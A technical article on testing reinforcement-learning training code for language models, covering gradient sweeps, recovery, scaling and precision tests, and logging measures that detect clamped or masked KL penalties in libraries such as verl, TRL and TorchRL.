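Developers can find most zeroed gradients without training a model. A loss function takes only log-probabilities, rewards and masks, so a test can supply made-up numbers, including deviations that a short trial run would never reach.

### A sweep over deviations

The test below sets one token's log-ratio to positive and negative values between 0.1 and 20 nats in size. At each value, it computes the gradient of the trainer's complete loss with the penalty on and with it off. The difference between these gradients is the corrective gradient.

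```
for direction in (+1, -1):     # token above, then below, the reference
    last = 0
    for size in (0.1, 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 12, 20):
        policy, reference = make_log_probs(direction * size)
        on   = gradient(full_loss(policy, reference, beta), policy)
        off  = gradient(full_loss(policy, reference, 0), policy)
        push = direction * (on - off) / beta
        if push <= 0:            report(size, "zeroed or reversed")
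        elif push < last:        report(size, "falling")
        elif push < 1.1 * last:  report(size, "saturated")
        last = push
```

`full_loss` uses the same options as the real run, and the arithmetic is 64-bit so that rounding doesn't cause false reports. The table shows the push for four penalties in the loss, before the trainer averages over tokens. A positive push moves the token back toward the reference model.

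| Log-ratio $d$ (nats) | k1 | k2 | k3 | k3 with verl's clamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| −5 | −1 | 5 | 147 | 0 |
| −20 | −1 | 20 | 485 million | 0 |
| Report | Reversed below the reference | None | Saturated from 5 nats | Zeroed at 12 and −5 nats |

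Only k2 passes the sweep without a report. The gradient of unclamped k3 never falls, so a test that checked only for a falling gradient would accept it, even though that gradient is 485 million at −20 nats and could wreck an update. The sweep should therefore set an upper limit on the gradient too.

Training responds to the average over sampled tokens, which the sweep doesn't measure. A companion test can use a vocabulary of two tokens, weight each token's gradient by its probability under the policy, and compare the sum with the gradient of the exact KL. Suppose an exploit token has probability 0.5 under the policy and one in a million under the reference model. The exact gradient on the exploit's logit is 3.45. k2 matches it, while k3 gives 0.50, clamped k3 gives 0.25, and k1 gives zero. The same comparison works for k1 in the reward, given the equivalence that Liu and colleagues proved.

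### Testing the complete update

A test of the penalty function alone can pass even when a later step, such as TorchRL's shared drift mask, discards the gradient. The sweep therefore has to vary the distance from both the sampling policy and the reference, and include both positive and negative advantages.

Comparing loss values would miss some of these faults. With an advantage of −1, an importance ratio of 40 and a cap of 3, dual-clip PPO gives a loss of 3 and no gradient. PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* can cap the same ratio by raising the recorded sampling log-probability instead of clamping the ratio. Its loss is also 3, but it keeps a gradient of 3 on the token's log-probability, which pushes that log-probability down.

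Subtracting the run with $\beta=0$ doesn't show whether normalization has weakened a KL loss relative to the reward. The test should therefore also record the penalty's contribution to the update divided by the reward's, for groups with success rates of, say, 50 and 99 percent.

A test for optimizer faults has to measure how a full step changes a small model's weights. Testing a rule that skips unusual steps also requires a history of earlier steps. For OLMo-core's rule, the test would run 128 ordinary steps, then a batch with a large penalty, and check whether that batch changed the weights.

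Some faults appear only when two options are on together. Ten on-off options have 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs. Testing each pair at 14 log-ratios, three distances from the sampling policy and both signs of the advantage takes 3,780 cases. Each case involves only a few tokens, so a laptop could probably run them all in minutes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in TRL. The library can multiply each token's KL by that token's importance ratio, a correction that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses. When a user also chose to compute importance ratios over whole answers, the code multiplied every token's KL by one averaged ratio. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and benchmark scores were plausible. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's formula. The number of affected runs is unknown.

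The sweep could have found this mistake, because it would show the penalty's gradient saturating when it should grow. On fresh samples all the ratios equal 1, so the penalty has the right value. But if the code differentiates the averaged ratio, a token at 10 nats gets a gradient of about 1 plus the answer's mean KL, instead of 10.

### The verl fix of April 2026

The k3+ option in verl had crashed ever since it was added. According to MaxwellJryao, the developer who fixed it, the function passed the full name "k3+" to a helper that recognized only "k3". A one-line fix removed the plus sign before passing the name to the helper.

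MaxwellJryao added two tests. One checks that each of five estimators with a plus sign in its name returns the same value as the version without it. The other checks that k3+ has exactly the same gradient as k2. The whole file of 22 tests ran in 4.79 seconds on an ordinary processor. verl's automated checks now run the new tests on code changes.

The value test alone would have caught the crash. The gradient test guards against a fault that the value test would miss. In verl's code, only the k2 terms supply a gradient, so a later edit that removed them would leave the value unchanged but make the gradient zero for every token.

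Both tests call only the penalty function, so they can't detect when a mask later drops the KL loss or when a user mistakenly chooses k3+ for a penalty in the reward.

### Scaling, recovery, precision and ablation

Doubling the penalty coefficient $\beta$ should double the penalty's gradient before the optimizer acts. A scaling test computes the total gradient on one saved batch with the coefficient set to 0, $\beta$ and $2\beta$, and checks that the gradient changes by the same nonzero amount from 0 to $\beta$ as from $\beta$ to $2\beta$. The test requires three backward passes.

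The scaling test catches a coefficient that never reaches the loss, such as the one on the reward-side penalty that verl's GDPO function ignores. It also catches whitening. If the penalty and the reward contribute equally to the whitened advantages, doubling $\beta$ raises the penalty's contribution by only 26 percent. But the test misses saturation, and it misses clamped tokens if other tokens in the batch still have a gradient. It also passes a k1 penalty in the loss, because the k1 gradient doubles exactly even though it is useless.

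A recovery test checks whether training can move a drifted model back toward the reference model. The team fine-tunes a copy of the reference until it often writes some odd phrase, sets the task reward to zero, and trains with the real configuration. Separate code without clamps or masks measures the KL to the reference on fixed prompts. The KL should fall during training.

The test's result depends on how probable the odd phrase is at the start. Suppose the phrase is a single token that the reference model writes once in a million times. With plain gradient descent on average gradients, reducing its probability from 90 to 10 percent takes about 7 times as many steps with k3 as with k2, and about 32 times as many with verl's clamped k3. From 95 percent, the model never recovers with clamped k3, because every token is past one of the clamping limits. A team that started its test at 50 percent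 would see a slow recovery and might accept it.

A recovery test covers the whole system, including the optimizer and the number format. It also exposes filters that drop groups with equal rewards, because they discard every group when all rewards are zero. It misses dilution, because no reward competes with the penalty. A second run would catch dilution if it rewarded the odd phrase weakly enough that the penalty should overcome the reward. The recovery test takes a lot of compute because it needs a drifted model and perhaps a few hundred training steps, though a small model is often enough.

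A precision test compares gradients across number formats and needs a rule for how much disagreement to allow. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a rule that Amazon uses to check language-model training. Their system runs one training step in the framework and again in a separate 32-bit implementation, then computes the relative difference for each group of weights:

$$s=\frac{\|g-g_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

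The check fails if $s$ is more than four times the measured noise, which is the larger of the difference between two identical runs and the difference between BF16 and 32-bit runs of the reference code. In the set-ups examined, healthy steps reached at most 3.44 times the noise and failing steps with known defects reached at least 4.35 times, so the limit of 4 leaves little margin on either side.

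Applying this rule to the total gradient could miss a disabled penalty. If the penalty supplies 1 percent of the gradient's norm and the noise is also 1 percent, removing the penalty changes $s$ by about 1 percent, which is below the 4 percent limit. The test therefore has to compare the penalty's gradient alone. Even then, it misses a clamp that behaves the same way in every format. The test takes seconds with artificial log-probabilities, but a real model needs an additional 32-bit step.

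Rounding in the optimizer shows up only in the weights. In one run that Wen and colleagues checked, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old value, although the loss looked normal. Dirhoussi and colleagues found that the mismatched formats stopped their model from learning at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but caused no failure at $10^{-5}$, so a test at the higher rate would have missed the problem.

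When a test fails, removing one mechanism at a time can locate the cause. Dirhoussi and colleagues kept the 32-bit gradients but replaced the importance ratio, first with 1 and then with a ratio computed in BF16. Both versions learned the task, which ruled out the gradients as the cause. The researchers then confirmed that the clip was the cause by training without it.

A change that locates a fault isn't always a good fix. With the ratio set to 1, the average KL from the old policy was 2.56, compared with 0.33 with the BF16 ratio. Ablating one mechanism at a time also fails when two mechanisms each zero the same gradient, because the other still zeroes it. Starting with every mechanism off and adding them one by one avoids this. Either method takes about one short run per mechanism, or a few seconds each if the sweep already reproduces the failure.

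### Measures to log during training

Tests before training can't show how often real tokens reach a limit. For that, the trainer has to compute an unclamped KL estimate $K_t$ for every token $t$ the policy wrote, before applying any mask. The share of the total KL that masked tokens carry is then

$$M=\frac{\sum_{t\ \text{masked}}K_t}{\sum_t K_t}$$

k3 suits this purpose because it is never negative, which keeps $M$ between 0 and 1. PyTorch's token-level k3 function gives unbiased estimates only when the current policy generated the tokens, so the measure is approximate on a reused batch.

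The trainer can also log the share of tokens whose values are clamped. Suppose a batch has 9,980 ordinary tokens with an average KL of 0.02 and 20 exploit tokens with a log-ratio of 12 nats.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean KL, no clamp or mask | 0.042 |
| Mean KL, clamped at 10 | 0.040 |
| Mean KL, exploit tokens masked | 0.020 |
| Share of tokens at the clamp | 0.2% |
| Share of total KL from the exploit tokens | 52% |

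More than half of the drift gets no correction, but the mean KL looks low in every row, and masking the exploit tokens halves it. *What Broke & Why* suggests intervening when the KL passes about 0.5, a starting point that each team should adjust. An alarm set at that level on the mean KL per token would not go off here.

Some existing logs have the same weakness. verl averages its KL from the old policy over only the tokens that remain after rejection, and the standard version of this KL estimate lets positive and negative differences cancel. Its CISPO loss doesn't use dual clipping, so it always logs zero for the dual-clip measure, `pg_clipfrac_lower`, and a zero on the dashboard can mean that the trainer measured nothing.

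The gradient norm of each loss term shows more directly than its value whether a KL loss is working. PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* returns loss terms separately for logging, but a clamped penalty can have a large value and no gradient. Measuring the gradients takes an additional backward pass, which would add less than 2 percent to the computation for weight updates if done every 50 steps. A penalty in the reward has no separate loss term, so the trainer would have to compute the advantages with and without it and compare the two policy gradients.

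A small gradient norm is ambiguous by itself. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) tracked gradient norms while small models learned from larger ones, and notes that a small norm can accompany either successful learning or a plateau. The penalty's gradient is also small in two cases: when the policy is close to the reference, and when a clamp has disabled the penalty. Plotting the norm against the unclamped KL separates these cases, because the gradient of a working k2 penalty should grow as the KL rises.

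Monitoring also needs to check whether skipped steps coincide with high KL. If a run skips 20 of 1,000 steps for reasons unrelated to drift, about two of the skips should fall in the 10% of batches with the highest KL. If 15 do, the skip rule is probably discarding corrections to drift. This check requires the KL of skipped batches, which the trainer may not record if it logs only completed updates.

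Training monitors should plot disagreement between the trainer and the text generator as a separate curve. In an experiment that deliberately distorted token weights, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that this disagreement became abnormal before the entropy or the gradient norm did. *Rollout Cards* (2026) mentions a tool that a verl user built to detect it token by token. Hugging Face added more general diagnostics to TRL in January 2026 with the Post-Training Toolkit, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026).

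### Tools that detect silent training errors

TrainCheck is the best-known detector of silent training errors. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues presented it in *Training with Confidence* at the OSDI systems conference in 2025. The tool records healthy training programs, infers rules that held throughout, such as "an optimizer step changes the model's weights", and checks new runs against those rules.

One of the cases that motivated TrainCheck was a gradient-clipping bug in DeepSpeed. While Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, DeepSpeed clipped the gradients of certain layers on only one GPU. Copies of those layers that should have stayed identical drifted apart for 10 days before anyone noticed, while the loss looked normal. In a small reproduction of the bug, TrainCheck detected the error one step after clipping first took effect.

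Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors and compared several detectors:

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20 |
| Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient norm | 2 of 20 |
| Checks on tensor shapes | 1 of 20 |

TrainCheck caught all 18 within one training step. Its false-positive rate was below 2 percent when it learned from five or six healthy programs, and it usually slowed realistic training by less than 2 percent.

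These results don't carry over to safety penalties. None of the 20 errors involved reinforcement learning. TrainCheck stores tensors as hashes (short codes that show whether two tensors are identical), so it can't analyze their values in detail. With a clamped KL penalty, the reward still changes the weights at every step, so a rule that steps must change weights would still be satisfied. TrainCheck might detect skipped steps, but it would need another rule to check whether they coincided with high KL.

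*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) runs 18 checks on a single batch before training, with a median time of one second per check. On 191 models from unfamiliar families, the checks detected 78 percent of injected bugs, compared with 48 percent for a training monitor. However, such a tool could detect only 3 of the 18 real silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection. One check flags weights that receive no gradient, but it would usually miss a disabled penalty because the reward supplies a gradient to the same weights.

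Wen and colleagues' system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Checks against a trusted reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the system's separate check for stable training. The system's published checks cover data, checkpoints, gradients and optimizer updates, but they recompute an ordinary text-prediction loss, with no reward or KL penalty.

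None of the three tools, as published, tests whether a penalty still has an effect after masking, clipping and normalization, but their methods would apply. A team could add the sweep to a single-batch checker, or use k2 without clamps as the trusted reference in a system like Amazon's.

### Intended saturation and false alarms

A sweep that failed every saturated penalty would reject some deliberate designs. MiniMax-01's bounded penalty is meant to level off, and GRPO users may accept k3's ceiling in exchange for smaller updates. Norm clipping limits the size of every correction. Gwardys uses failures for near-certain bugs and warnings for suspicious findings that may be legitimate. By that standard, a zeroed or reversed gradient should fail and a saturated one should produce a warning.

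A team can reduce repeated warnings by storing the intended curve for each penalty, for example "grows up to 5 nats, then stays constant", and failing the test only when the code differs from it. Wen and colleagues also insert a known fault wherever a tolerance might hide one, and require the check to catch it. For the sweep, a team would add a clamp to a copy of the loss and confirm that the report changes.

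Zeroed gradients can be intentional. A mask that drops a token because of a routing error should raise $M$ for that batch, since the faulty token may have an enormous apparent KL. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence, and a team could wait for several in a row before acting. *What Broke & Why* recommends a similar delay for entropy, with action after about ten consecutive steps below a floor of 0.10. However, an exploit that spreads within a few batches could take hold during the wait.

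Even a persistent alarm may not identify the faulty part, because different causes can produce similar changes in reward or entropy (*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, 2026). Predicting failure from ordinary training curves is also hard. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and statistical forecasters the first fifth of real training runs, and no method reliably picked out the runs that later failed. An alarm on $M$ or on the penalty's gradient is more specific, and the team can check it by saving the batch and recomputing the loss on it with one mechanism removed.
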